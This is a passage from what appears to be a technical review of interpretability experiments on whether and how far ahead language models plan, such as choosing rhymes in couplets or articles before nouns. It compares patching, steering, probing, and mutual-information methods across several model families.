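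Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that either the transcoder missed some features or the model doesn't always plan. They report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists and make no claim about how common it is. Since both the model and the transcoder are private, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment exactly.

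In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Jacopin tried a similar design on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He had no way to trace features back from a completed line, so he searched the open transcoders for features whose directions promote rhyming words. His first prompts stopped just before the rhyme. As in Haiku, the intervention worked at only one position, but this was almost always the last token of the prompt, and the intervention had no effect at the newline.

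The location of the largest effect is weak evidence about planning. When Jacopin injected random features, 25 of 30 also had their largest effect on their own preferred word at the last token. A direction added there can affect the output directly, whereas one added earlier can affect it only through attention.

He then ended the prompts at the newline, so the model had to write the whole line. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, "around" was the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples when it was injected at the newline, and in none without the injection. The rhyme hardly changed. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out," which still rhymes with "about" in the prompt.

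The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but some of them only repeated "around" at the end. When Jacopin counted only lines without the word "around", the number fell from 17 to 0. He chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but it shows that when the injected word alone counts as success, a study may report a changed plan even though the intervention only inserted a word.

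In Haiku, by contrast, the injected word usually appeared at the end of a coherent line. The models differ greatly in capability, but the injected features also differ. Jacopin selected features that promote a word immediately, which may be unsuitable for testing a plan. In one small Qwen model, replacing a single injected feature raised the word's probability from 3.5 times its baseline to 33,860 times, though this was still only 0.9%. The best injection strength also varied from 1 to 25 between setups, and Lindsey and colleagues do not state the strength they used.

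### Patching the newline between two couplets

Activation patching doesn't require a search for features. A researcher writes two prompts that are identical except for the word that sets the rhyme. In one of the five pairs that Ma and Rui used, the original prompt has the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the other prompt, called the donor, has "She felt a sudden sense of fear."

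The researcher runs the donor prompt and saves the hidden state at the newline after some layer. They then run the original prompt, and when the model reaches the same layer and position, they replace its state with the saved one. The model computes the remaining layers and writes the second line as usual. Whenever later tokens attend to the newline, they now read what those layers computed from the donor's state. If the line ends in a word like "appear", which rhymes with "fear", the patch has changed the rhyme. The measure is

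patching effect = share of patched lines with the donor's rhyme − share of unpatched lines with the donor's rhyme

The two first lines must have the same number of tokens so that each state comes from the corresponding position. The donor words should rarely rhyme with the original. "Fright" and "light" would be a useless pair because the patch could appear to succeed without changing anything.

The choice of layer matters because the information arrives at the newline partway through the model. If a researcher patches the newline at too early a layer, a later layer can still attend to "fright" and bring in the original rhyme. If the patch comes too late, the layers that pass the rhyme on may already have used the old state. Researchers therefore need to test each layer separately or replace the state at every layer at once, which transfers everything the donor's newline could contribute.

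Ma and Rui tested each layer with 20 samples per pair. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word of the first line in early layers changed the rhyme, but this effect fell sharply around layer 30. At the same depth, replacing the state at the newline began to change the rhyme. This effect peaked at layer 33 of 62, where 63% of lines took the donor's rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). The model seems to copy the rhyme to the newline at about layer 30 and rely mainly on that copy afterward.

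No other model the researchers tested did this. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer, even though probes could decode the rhyme well there. Patching the last word still changed the rhyme. The table gives the share of lines that took the donor's rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at once.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Newline |
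|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The high figures for the last word show that the method works on these models, which makes the near-zero figures at the newline more convincing. Replacing the last word's state with zeros, or with a state from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the donor's rhyme, so the effect at the last word depends on the contents of the donor's state.

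A large effect at the last word does not show that the model chose its rhyme early. The hidden state there has to identify "fright" because "fright" is the current word, so replacing that state is almost like editing the prompt. A model that looked up the rhyme only at the end of the second line would respond the same way, and so would a fully myopic model, since it can still attend to that word. The newline is much more informative for testing a lookahead restriction.

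To find out how the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui ranked the attention heads by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word. Replacing the output of any single head had no effect. They then used path patching, which isolates a route through the model in two runs. In the first run, they replaced only the state at the last word and recorded each head's output at the newline. In the second, they left the prompt unchanged and inserted the recorded outputs of selected heads.

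The top five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole newline state. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did the MLPs at the newline. However, 57% was the highest result among the sets of heads tested. Sets of five to nine heads changed the rhyme in 44% to 57% of lines, or roughly 70% to 90% of the full effect, and a set of 15 changed it in only 32%.

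These results rest on five pairs of couplets, and at layer 33 the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui correctly treat the pair as the unit of independence, which is why their interval is so wide. It is also unclear whether the state at the newline records a specific word, such as "appear", or only that the line must rhyme with "fear". Either would have the same effect on the score, which accepts any word with the right sound. Checking whether patched lines tend to end in the same word as the donor's own lines would help show which it is.

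The experiment also counts only the last word, so it tests forward planning but not backward planning. The prompts Ma and Rui list include the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model could not adapt those words. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that a patched-in state might influence the line even if the model normally makes little use of the newline. Removing the rhyme from the newline without replacing it, and checking whether the model rhymes less often, would address that doubt.

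Jacopin's patching of Gemma 2 2B produced the donor's rhyme in fewer than 1% of lines, which agrees with what Ma and Rui found in every model except the largest Gemma. Jacopin's sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 1.4%. The patch did transfer some information, since 33 lines opened with the donor's rhyme word, compared with 4 normally, but it had no detectable effect on the ending several words later.

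He also ran useful controls. Replacing a state with itself changed nothing, which confirms that the code patches correctly, and a donor ending in a different word with the same sound did not significantly change how often the model rhymed. The test is limited by the model's ability to rhyme. Without any patch, the model produced the expected rhyme in only 28% of lines, so even if it always stored its rhyme at the newline, the effect could have been only about that large. That is still far larger than the difference he observed.

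A null result from patching a single position may also mean that the model stores the same information elsewhere, and that what remains is enough to produce the original rhyme. Patching the newline and the last word separately and then together would test this. If the rhyme changes only when both are patched, the model stores a copy at each position.

### Steering with a mean difference

Patching transfers one state from one prompt. Steering uses an average over many prompts, which cancels out most of what is particular to any single line. *What's the plan?* applies it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To push a model from rhymes like "sing" to rhymes like "light", the researchers collected first lines with each ending and averaged the hidden states at one position and layer:

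v = m × (mean state for lines ending in "-ight" − mean state for lines ending in "-ing")

They then added v, scaled by a multiplier m, to the hidden state of a new line ending in "-ing", at the same position and layer, and let the model write the rest. In theory, the natural value of m is 1, but they used 1.5 because slightly larger values worked more consistently.

The study covered ten rhyme families. For each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines, of which 85 were used to compute the averages and 20 were used for testing. With 50 samples per test line, each comparison uses 1,000 couplets. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct one. The researchers chose the layer and position where steering worked best, so these are best-case figures for each model.

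Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it worked slightly less well than at the last word. The researchers think some information bypasses the newline because later positions also read the last word directly. This fits Ma and Rui's patching results, where the newline accounted for most but not all of the effect in Gemma 3 27B.

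Ma and Rui also checked their results by steering, with 100 training lines for each of ten rhyme families. In layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, steering at the newline produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering had no effect at the newline but worked at the last word. The rate for Gemma is higher than with patching, possibly because a multiplier of 1.5 has a stronger effect than any natural state would. A steering rate is therefore a weaker measure than a patching rate of how much the model normally relies on a position.

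An average difference includes everything that differs on average between the two groups of lines. Lines ending in "night" or "light" probably mention stars and lamps more often than lines ending in "sing". A vector built from these two groups may therefore push the second line towards the topic of light as well as the sound "-ight", and either could produce the word "light". Building the vector from lines on matched topics, or testing it on couplets about a different topic, would reduce this problem.

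After repeating the method on three of the smaller models, Jacopin raised another concern, that a fixed multiplier may steer each model by a very different amount. The vector was almost 30 times as long in Gemma 2 2B as in Llama 3.2 1B. Steering cut the share of rhyming lines from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it in Gemma 2 2B. However, his check used one fixed layer, about 80% of the way through each model, while *What's the plan?* describes searching for the best layer, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

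### Testing whether the earlier words fit

Changing the last word shows at most forward planning. Researchers have tested backward planning in several ways.

*What's the plan?* introduces a regeneration metric. For example, a model might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick" as a second line to rhyme with "brick". The test removes the first line and the last word, then has the same model complete "And stood for years, enduring every". The prompt no longer requires a rhyme with "brick". If the model still chooses "trick", or another word with that sound, more often than chance, the words it wrote earlier must have made that ending more likely.

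Every model scored above chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other rhyme families appeared. They then regenerated the endings of steered lines. The new rhyme reappeared about as often as the original rhyme had in ordinary lines, so steering had changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In the "brick" example, steering towards "-ain" changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain".

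This is good evidence that models adapt some words to the ending, although topic could again explain part of it. A line about darkness is likely to end in "night" whether or not the model adapted the earlier words to it. The steered lines don't fully rule this out, because the steering vector can carry a topic too.

Hanna and Ameisen used a different test on five Qwen-3 models and reached a more negative conclusion. At the end of a couplet's first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and injected the features for another couplet's rhyme sound. In the larger models, the second line took the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The effect is substantial given how often these models fail to rhyme anyway, and Hanna and Ameisen count it as forward planning.

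They then removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and asked the model to finish each while still steering towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have been easier to complete with that rhyme. The model did about equally well with both lines. Without steering, it completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The words before the ending seemed to suit both rhymes about equally well.

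Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, both of which pushed the model strongly toward the new rhyme whatever came before it. Their test could therefore easily miss a slight preference for that rhyme in the earlier words. The regeneration metric removes the first line and the steering, so it is more sensitive to weak preparation, but also to any accidental link between topic and ending. Running both tests on the same lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

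Hanna and Ameisen also traced features to find how the larger Qwen models usually rhyme. The ending has little effect on how the model writes most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark this position make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. This explains why patching the last word had an effect in Qwen3-32B but patching the newline did not.

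Occasionally, a feature for a specific word became active a few words early, such as a "night" feature before the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen injected such features into children's stories, larger models more often adapted the preceding words to produce a coherent phrase, but few outputs did so overall. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

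*What's the plan?* traced a similar process in Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads attended to the first line's last word and newline throughout the second line, but they affected the output mostly near the end of that line. In four examples, the two heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the choice of the next word.

### Planning for the next word but one

Grammatical agreement is a simpler test because the planned word comes right after the word that must agree with it. Hanna and Ameisen tested many descriptions like their "accountant" example and checked whether the models wrote "an" when the coming noun required it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", which is far more common. Qwen-3 14B wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, and the models in between improved steadily with size.

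When the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded, features for words like "accountant" were usually active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features did not have this effect.

The researchers tested whether the direction for "accountant" just happens to point towards "an" as well. They boosted the planning features while freezing all the others, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly, and most of the benefit disappeared. The "accountant" feature therefore seems to work largely by activating other features that promote "an", as expected if the model uses the planned noun to choose the article.

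In a second task, the models had to choose "is" or "are" after a description such as five dogs of which four leave. All the models could produce the right number when given the correct verb, but the smaller ones wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". These smaller models could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb before it. Results were much weaker in a Spanish version, where the choice was between "el" and "la", and few planning features were active.

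*What's the plan?* found a similar effect when steering between nouns such as "eye" and "heart" at the end of a question. In all 23 models, steering towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common before the noun. But the average state for questions about hearts could include a tendency to say "a" that doesn't depend on the noun, and adding the steering vector would transfer that tendency along with the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's test with frozen features comes closer to isolating the noun's influence.

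These tasks meet both conditions for planning, but they are poor tests of a lookahead restriction. Representing "accountant" in advance helps the model predict "an", the next token, so a perfectly restricted model could learn to plan this way.

### Why the researchers disagree about small models

*What's the plan?* calls implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models from about 1 billion parameters. The other studies express much more doubt about implicit planning in models of that size.

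| Study | Where it intervened in couplets | What counted as planning | Conclusion about small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What's the plan?* | Last word and newline | A changed ending and earlier words that favor it | They plan, though less strongly than large ones |
| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | The same two conditions, with a stricter test of fit | Early signs at 4 to 8 billion parameters, but little before that |
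| Ma and Rui | Last word and newline | A changed rhyme after patching the newline | None below 27 billion parameters |
| Jacopin | Newline | A changed rhyme after intervening at the newline | No plan found up to 2.6 billion parameters |

Much of the disagreement comes from the position tested. The experiments mostly agree that, in small models, changing the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, but changing the newline does not. Researchers differ on whether the effect at the last word is evidence of a plan. *What's the plan?* counts it as forward planning because the state determines a word that comes much later. But the last word already sets the rhyme, so the model may only be looking up a constraint when it needs it. Successful steering at the last word is therefore weak evidence of planning by itself, and the study's case for small models depends mainly on the regeneration metric.

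That metric deserves more weight than Jacopin's null results might suggest. He tested whether the newline holds the rhyme. A model that retrieves the rhyme halfway through the second line would fail his test, even if it chose all the remaining words to fit. He also measured only the rhyme, so he could not have detected that choice of words. He describes the newline plan as "not recovered" in these models and does not claim to have refuted it.

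The findings on articles appear to conflict because the papers use different definitions. Hanna and Ameisen tested what models write without intervention, and the smallest ones never wrote "an". *What's the plan?* tested whether pushing a model towards a noun changes its choice of article, and it did in every model. Hanna and Ameisen also got some of the failing models to write "an" by boosting a feature that was too weak to have that effect alone. The mechanism can therefore exist in a small model without being strong enough to determine what it normally writes.

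Size also matters, but it can't be the only factor. Gemma 2 9B responds to steering at the newline, while Llama-3.1-70B does not, despite having almost eight times as many parameters. Ma and Rui leave open why Gemma-3-27B differs, though training and architecture are the obvious candidates. Nobody has published matched tests of the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown how far the pattern extends.

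Training after the initial next-token stage may be part of the answer. *What's the plan?* found higher planning scores in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. Jacopin used only base models, which rhymed in none of his tests without help and in up to 78% when he first showed them rhyming lines. When a model rarely rhymes, an experimenter has little rhyming behavior to change. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why later training could help: in ordinary next-token training, a model that fails to write "an" is still given the correct article before it predicts the noun, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning on its own text, it does have to.

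Finally, steering with a strong vector is biased toward finding a plan, because it can produce behavior that the model would rarely show unprompted. A feature search is biased toward finding none, because it can miss a plan that no feature represents clearly. Patching has neither problem, and it provides the strongest evidence against a plan at the newline in small models. Jacopin obtained the same patching result as Ma and Rui, with different models, prompts and sample sizes.

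The evidence best fits the explanation that small models retrieve the first line's rhyme sound late in the second line, then adjust the last few words to match it. Whether this counts as planning depends partly on how the term is defined, but it differs from what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, where a particular word was active before the second line began.

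## How well decoding measures planning depth

The experiments described so far give yes-or-no answers about particular positions. Comparing two models is easier with a number, such as how many tokens ahead each model plans. There are at least three reasonable ways to calculate such a number, and they can give very different results for the same model.

### Three definitions of depth

The probe horizon is the largest distance at which a probe beats the text-only baseline by more than a chosen threshold θ, measured over many positions in a text:

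probe horizon = largest k for which A_probe(k) − A_text(k) > θ

The other definitions start from a particular word that the model writes at position r and work backward:

decodable depth = r − (earliest position from which a probe can predict the word)

causal depth = r − (earliest position at which changing the hidden state changes the word)

Suppose a model writes "night" as token 20. If a probe can first predict it at token 12, and patching can first change it at token 17, the decodable depth is 8 and the causal depth is 3.

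Causal depth comes closest to measuring planning, but it captures only a plan's effect on the planned word, not on the words leading up to it. A model could store a rhyme at the start of a line and ignore it until the last word. *What's the plan?* includes measures of how early a plan begins to affect the wording. The researchers steer the model toward a new rhyme and compare its predictions with and without steering at each token of the second line. They then count the tokens that follow the first clear difference, such as a change in the most probable token.

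The prompt can also inflate causal depth. Lengthening "The capital of Texas is" to "The capital of Texas, as every schoolchild knows, is" adds several tokens to the causal depth, although the model may do the same lookup. The measure is therefore more informative at positions after the prompt has stated the constraint, such as the newline in a couplet.

### How the threshold sets the answer

The probe horizon depends heavily on θ, because accuracy usually declines gradually. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the problem.

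| Distance k | Probe accuracy | Text-only baseline | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 36% | 22 |
| 2 | 41% | 25% | 16 |
| 3 | 31% | 19% | 12 |
| 4 | 23% | 16% | 7 |
| 5 | 18% | 14% | 4 |
| 6 | 15% | 12% | 3 |
| 7 | 12% | 11% | 1 |
| 8 | 11% | 11% | 0 |

The same model has a depth of 3 tokens with a threshold of 10 points and 6 tokens with a threshold of 2 points. Neither threshold is more correct than the other.

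Using statistical significance as the threshold doesn't solve this, because the measured depth then depends on the size of the test set. Suppose exactly one of the probe and the baseline is right on 20% of the test items. The 95% margin on the gain is then about 6 percentage points with 200 items, 2 with 2,000 and 0.6 with 20,000. For the invented curve, these margins give depths of 4, 6 and 7 tokens. A researcher who tests two models on different amounts of text could therefore find a difference in depth that doesn't exist.

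The definition also relies on the gain falling steadily with distance, but in couplets Ma and Rui could decode the rhyme better from the newline than from the token after it. The largest k that passes the threshold may therefore be 8 even if some shorter distances fail. It is safer to publish the whole curve with its margins and, if a single number is needed, to fix θ before seeing the results.

### Tests that sample a single distance

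A rhyme experiment at the newline tests only one distance, set by the length of the line. In Ma and Rui's couplets, it was about eight tokens. If the models had written 12-token lines, the same mechanism would have produced a depth of 12. A model that chose its rhyme four tokens before the end of the line would fail the test as completely as one that never chose early.

Two changes would make the test a more useful measurement. Researchers could ask for lines of different lengths and see whether the newline's influence fades as the lines get longer. They could also intervene at every token of the second line to find where the influence begins. Ma and Rui patched only the first few tokens of the second line, at all layers at once, and this never produced the donor's rhyme.

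Tests of the choice between "a" and "an" cover only the shortest distance that can count as planning. When a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", the article is at k = 1 and "accountant" begins at k = 2. Adding an adjective doesn't increase the distance, because the article then has to fit the adjective, as "an" fits "experienced" in "an experienced accountant". Success therefore shows a depth of at least 2, and a model that plans 2 tokens ahead will get the same score as one that plans 20.

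Grammatical agreement in other languages could test lookahead over longer distances. A German article must match the gender of its noun even when several adjectives come between them, so a researcher could vary the number of adjectives while keeping the noun the same. Hanna and Ameisen's weak results for Spanish articles suggest that such a test would need a model with a good command of the language.

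### Tokenizers and kinds of text

Tokens can cover different amounts of text in different models. Ma and Rui note that Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat a comma followed by a line break as one token, while Gemma-3 treats them as two. In the same couplet, the last word of the first line is therefore one token before the newline in Qwen3 and Llama-3 but two tokens before it in Gemma-3.

Planning depth in tokens depends on how a model splits words. Suppose two models have both selected "accountant" as the next word, but one uses whole words as tokens and the other uses single letters. The first has a depth of 1 token and the second a depth of 10. Hanna and Ameisen allowed for split words by counting a feature as relevant to planning if it promoted the planned word or only its beginning. Depth in words or characters is more meaningful than depth in tokens for comparing model families.

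The kind of text matters at least as much. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) decoded up to eight tokens ahead while two models reasoned step by step through 12 kinds of task. The models were Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that the researchers had trained on the same tasks. Their probe compresses a hidden state to 256 numbers, applies a non-linear function, expands the result and passes it to the model's unembedding matrix.

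In the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Accuracy stayed high further ahead on tasks with a regular structure, such as counting digits. Probe accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B on every task, especially the structured ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic horizon". However, the 50% mark is a threshold on raw accuracy, not on gain. Reasoning that repeats a template is also easy to predict from the text, so the longer horizon on structured tasks may reflect the template more than planning.

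The same study shows how much two definitions can differ. One task asks whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times. In both models, a probe for the final answer performed at chance until the model had counted the last digit, and then gave the right answer a probability of at least 94%. This suggests a depth of one reasoning step.

On questions about common sense, a probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. Qwen3-32B's reasoning averaged more than 7,000 tokens across the tasks, so the answer could be decodable thousands of tokens before the model gave it. But on almost every task, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when told not to reason. Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression of the answer, which is more plausible than a plan for thousands of tokens of reasoning.

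### Measuring shared information instead

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, propose replacing probe accuracy with a measure of statistical dependence. They also tried ordinary probes on a 24-layer model with 0.3 billion parameters that they had trained on sentences from a formal grammar. The grammar is a set of rules that repeatedly expands symbols into shorter-range ones until only words remain. The model completed these sentences almost perfectly.

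The probes were two-layer networks. They received the hidden states from every layer and every position of the visible text, which could amount to more than half a million numbers. One set predicted the token at each distance ahead, and another predicted the model's last-layer hidden state at that position.

The token probes were clearly better than chance only for the immediate next token. The state probes had similar error at every distance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call these results inconclusive and attribute them partly to the size of the inputs and targets. They also argue that the results set an upper limit for linear probes, since a two-layer network can represent any linear probe. That is true of an ideal network, but with limited training data a simpler probe may do better on new text.

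The grammar's randomness could also explain the probes' failure. Expansions are chosen at random from several options, so even a predictor given all the rules might rarely get the token two steps ahead right. Comparing the probes with such a predictor would show how much of the failure comes from this randomness and how much from information missing from the model's hidden states.

Another objection is that a probe's score depends on how variable its target is. Let X be one of ten non-zero numbers, each equally likely. Let Y₁ always be 0, and let Y₂ equal X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that reads X predicts Y₁ perfectly and Y₂ poorly, even though X contains information about Y₂ and none about Y₁.

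This is a good argument against raw scores, but subtracting a baseline deals with part of the problem. Without X, one can already predict Y₁ perfectly, so the gain is zero, as it should be. For Y₂, accuracy is still misleading: the best guess is right half the time with or without X. The gain becomes visible if the scoring uses cross-entropy, measured in bits:

gain in bits = cross-entropy of the baseline − cross-entropy of the probe

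For Y₂ the gain is 2.66 − 1.00 = 1.66 bits, which equals the information that X and Y₂ share. Anyone measuring a probe horizon should therefore report the gain in bits as well as in accuracy.

### How the mutual-information method works

The quantity that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues estimate is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

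The mutual information between A and B is zero if they are independent. Estimating it directly for vectors with thousands of numbers is impractical, so the researchers first compress the hidden states. An encoder network turns a block of hidden states into a vector and replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original block from that entry. The researchers train this compressor only to reconstruct hidden states, not to predict later tokens.

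For the horizon experiments, one compressor assigned all the hidden states of the visible text, except those in the last layer, to one of 256 codes. Another assigned the last-layer state at a later position, which determines the token written there, to one of 64 codes. The researchers calculated the mutual information at each distance from how often each pair of codes occurred together, then divided every value by the largest one in the experiment.

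In tests on artificial data with known dependence, the method's estimates ranked stronger and weaker dependence in the right order for every codebook size tried. This supports comparisons within one experiment, the only kind the paper makes. The paper explicitly does not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

Counting pairs also requires a lot of data. With 256 and 64 codes, chance coincidences inflate the estimate by roughly

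(255 × 63) / (2N ln 2) bits

for N samples. That is about 0.12 bits for 100,000 samples and 0.01 for a million. The paper prints this correction with the opposite sign, which would double the error instead of removing it. The sample sizes in the study were large enough for the difference to be negligible, but someone reusing the formula on a small dataset should reverse it.

### What it found about horizon and branches

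Most of the experiments used smaller models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small. On the formal grammar, the hidden states of the visible text shared the most information with the state that produces the next token. They shared about one-fifth as much with the state ten tokens further on. The decline was similarly steep in the 0.3-billion-parameter model.

The pattern was different for finding paths through a graph. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, and the model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. In the short version, a correct answer has the form 1, a, b, 2, and the prompt's hidden states shared more information with b than with a. In a longer version with four intermediate nodes, the shared information stayed fairly high across the path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backward from the goal and conclude that the planning horizon depends on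 the task.

A simpler explanation for the short version is that the prompt alone makes b easier to predict than a, even without searching for a path. The goal appears in exactly two edges, one for each of the graph's two correct paths, while the start appears in at least four. Guessing from the goal's edges alone would therefore give the correct b half the time, while guessing from the start's edges alone would give the correct a at most a quarter of the time.

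The researchers also asked whether the model keeps track of a correct path that it doesn't take. They compared how much information the prompt's hidden states shared with that path and with a decoy that never reaches the goal. A ratio above 1 means the hidden states shared more information with the correct path.

| Task and training | Ratio | Share of paths correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short paths, next-token training | 7.60 | 92% |
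| Short paths, multi-token training | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long paths, next-token training | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long paths, multi-token training | 1.82 | 85% |

Multi-token training, which adds an objective for predicting several tokens ahead, had no consistent effect across the experiments. All the ratios are above 1, which the researchers call branch awareness. Neither the unused path nor the decoy shares intermediate nodes with the path the model wrote, so overlap can't explain the result. But only the unused path reaches the goal, so a model that had encoded just the two nodes next to the goal would also produce a ratio above 1, without evaluating the unused path as a route.

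These alternatives are hard to exclude because mutual information is symmetric and does not show cause. The prompt influences both the model's hidden states and its later output, so the two will share information whether or not the model uses any plan. Even the two-state chain, which needs no planning, produces a horizon of this kind. The mutual information between the current token and the token four steps ahead is 23% of its one-step value when each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and 83% when that probability is 0.99.

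Compression can also cause the test to miss a plan. On the short paths, the error in rebuilding the prompt's hidden states was 75% as large as the states themselves. The compressed code could easily have discarded a planned node, so low mutual information isn't evidence that a plan is absent.

The path task is well suited to a causal test because a has to match b. A researcher could replace the representation of b with that of the corresponding node on the other correct path and check whether the model also changes a. If it did, the model would be choosing an earlier token to fit a later one.

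### Different depths for one model family

More methods are available for Qwen3 than for any other model family. The table gives the depth that each result would suggest on its own.

| Method | Model size | Suggested depth |
|---|---|---|
| Probing at the newline (Ma and Rui) | 32B | About 8 tokens |
| Probing during reasoning (Xu and colleagues) | 32B | About 2 tokens or fewer on most tasks |
| Patching the newline (Ma and Rui) | 0.6B to 32B | No plan detected 8 tokens ahead |
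| Feature circuits for articles (Hanna and Ameisen) | 14B | At least 2 tokens |
| Feature circuits for couplets (Hanna and Ameisen) | 14B | Occasionally a few tokens |

The evidence best supports the view that Qwen3 models plan for the word after next, occasionally plan a short phrase, and do not rely on a rhyme held from the newline to the end of the line. The eight-token figure measures only how far ahead information can be decoded, since patching and steering at the newline had little effect on the rhyme in Qwen3-32B. The regeneration results in *What's the plan?* are compatible with this view, because a model could produce them by adapting only the last two or three words.

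Model size explains little of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits only in models of up to 14 billion parameters because no transcoders were available for Qwen3-32B, so their circuits don't rule out that it plans further ahead. The patching results make a plan stored at the newline unlikely in Qwen3-32B too, but they don't show whether it chooses a word halfway through the line, and no published experiment on the model has tested this.

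## Comparing a restricted model with an unrestricted one

The depth figures for Qwen3 all come from models with ordinary training, so they can't show what a lookahead restriction removes. Finding that out requires running the same tests on two models that differ only in the restriction. Two groups have examined the internals of myopically trained models, most of which were small and trained on artificial tasks.

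### Probing for a sine computed in advance

In the synthetic task from Wu and colleagues, the model may have to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten random numbers x. Computing sin(10x) at the position where x appears helps only later, when the model needs that sum.

This target avoids a common problem with probes, which is that a probe may compute the answer itself from the input. The function sin(10x) completes a full wave each time x increases by 0.63, so it rises and falls about six times between −2 and 2. A straight line can't follow it. If x has a normal distribution with variance 1, the correlation between x and sin(bx) is approximately

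√2 × b × e^(−b²/2)

For b = 10, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹, so a linear probe on x alone explains essentially none of the variation in sin(10x). If the probe succeeds on a hidden state, the model must have already computed the non-linear part.

Wu and colleagues fitted linear probes to each layer of unrestricted two-layer models, using 50,000 test sequences.

| Hidden state | What the probes could read |
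|---|---|
| Before the first layer | x, but no sines |
| After the first layer | The sine of the current number |
| After the second layer | The sine of the current number and of each of the previous ten |

The first layer seems to compute one sine at each position, and the second layer collects them. After the second layer, the ten earlier sines all correlated with the same direction in the hidden state, as they would if the model had stored only their sum. In that case, a probe for any one sine could explain at most 10% of that sine's variance, so a low score at this layer would not mean that the model had not used it.

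The researchers scored the probes on the same data they fitted them to, which can inflate the scores. Here the effect is negligible, because a probe with 128 inputs would explain only about 0.3% of the variance in 50,000 random targets.

They published these linear probes only for the unrestricted models. For a myopic model, they reported how strongly each number in the hidden state correlated with the inputs and the sines. They suggested that this model crudely approximates a brute-force method, in which the second layer reads ten raw numbers and tries to compute all ten sines at once.

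Correlations with single numbers are a weaker test than a probe. If a model mixed 128 independent features evenly across 128 numbers, each feature would have a correlation of only 0.09 with any one number, but a linear probe could recover all of them perfectly. The sine might therefore be present in the myopic model without showing up in these correlations.

The losses make that unlikely. The table gives them for different values of p, the probability that the target is a sum of sines.

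| Model | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

When every target is a sum, the myopic model scores 1.26, the same as a model that always answers zero. This is probably because x never helps at its own position in this version of the task, so myopic training doesn't reward the model for keeping x in the hidden state. When p is lower, x is sometimes the correct answer, so the model has to represent it, and later positions can make some use of it.

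### Multiplying with filler zeros

The multiplication experiments test the same idea on a more familiar task. Wu and colleagues wrote each number backward, starting with the ones, and padded it with zeros. With padding to four digits, 62 × 34 = 2108 becomes

2 6 0 0 * 4 3 0 0 = 8 0 1 2 0 0 0 0

The zeros after the second number give the model extra positions before it outputs the answer. Predicting a padding zero takes very little computation, so an unrestricted model can use these positions to start multiplying. Myopic training does not reward this.

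The researchers trained GPT-2-sized models from random initialization on 10 million examples with numbers of up to five digits. They padded the numbers to five digits in one version and to ten in the other, then tested each model on 1,024 products for every combination of lengths.

| Product | Myopic, padded to 5 | Myopic, padded to 10 | Unrestricted, padded to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits × 4 digits | 98% | 43% | 100% |
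| 5 digits × 4 digits | 82% | 22% | 100% |
| 5 digits × 5 digits | 39% | 5% | 99% |

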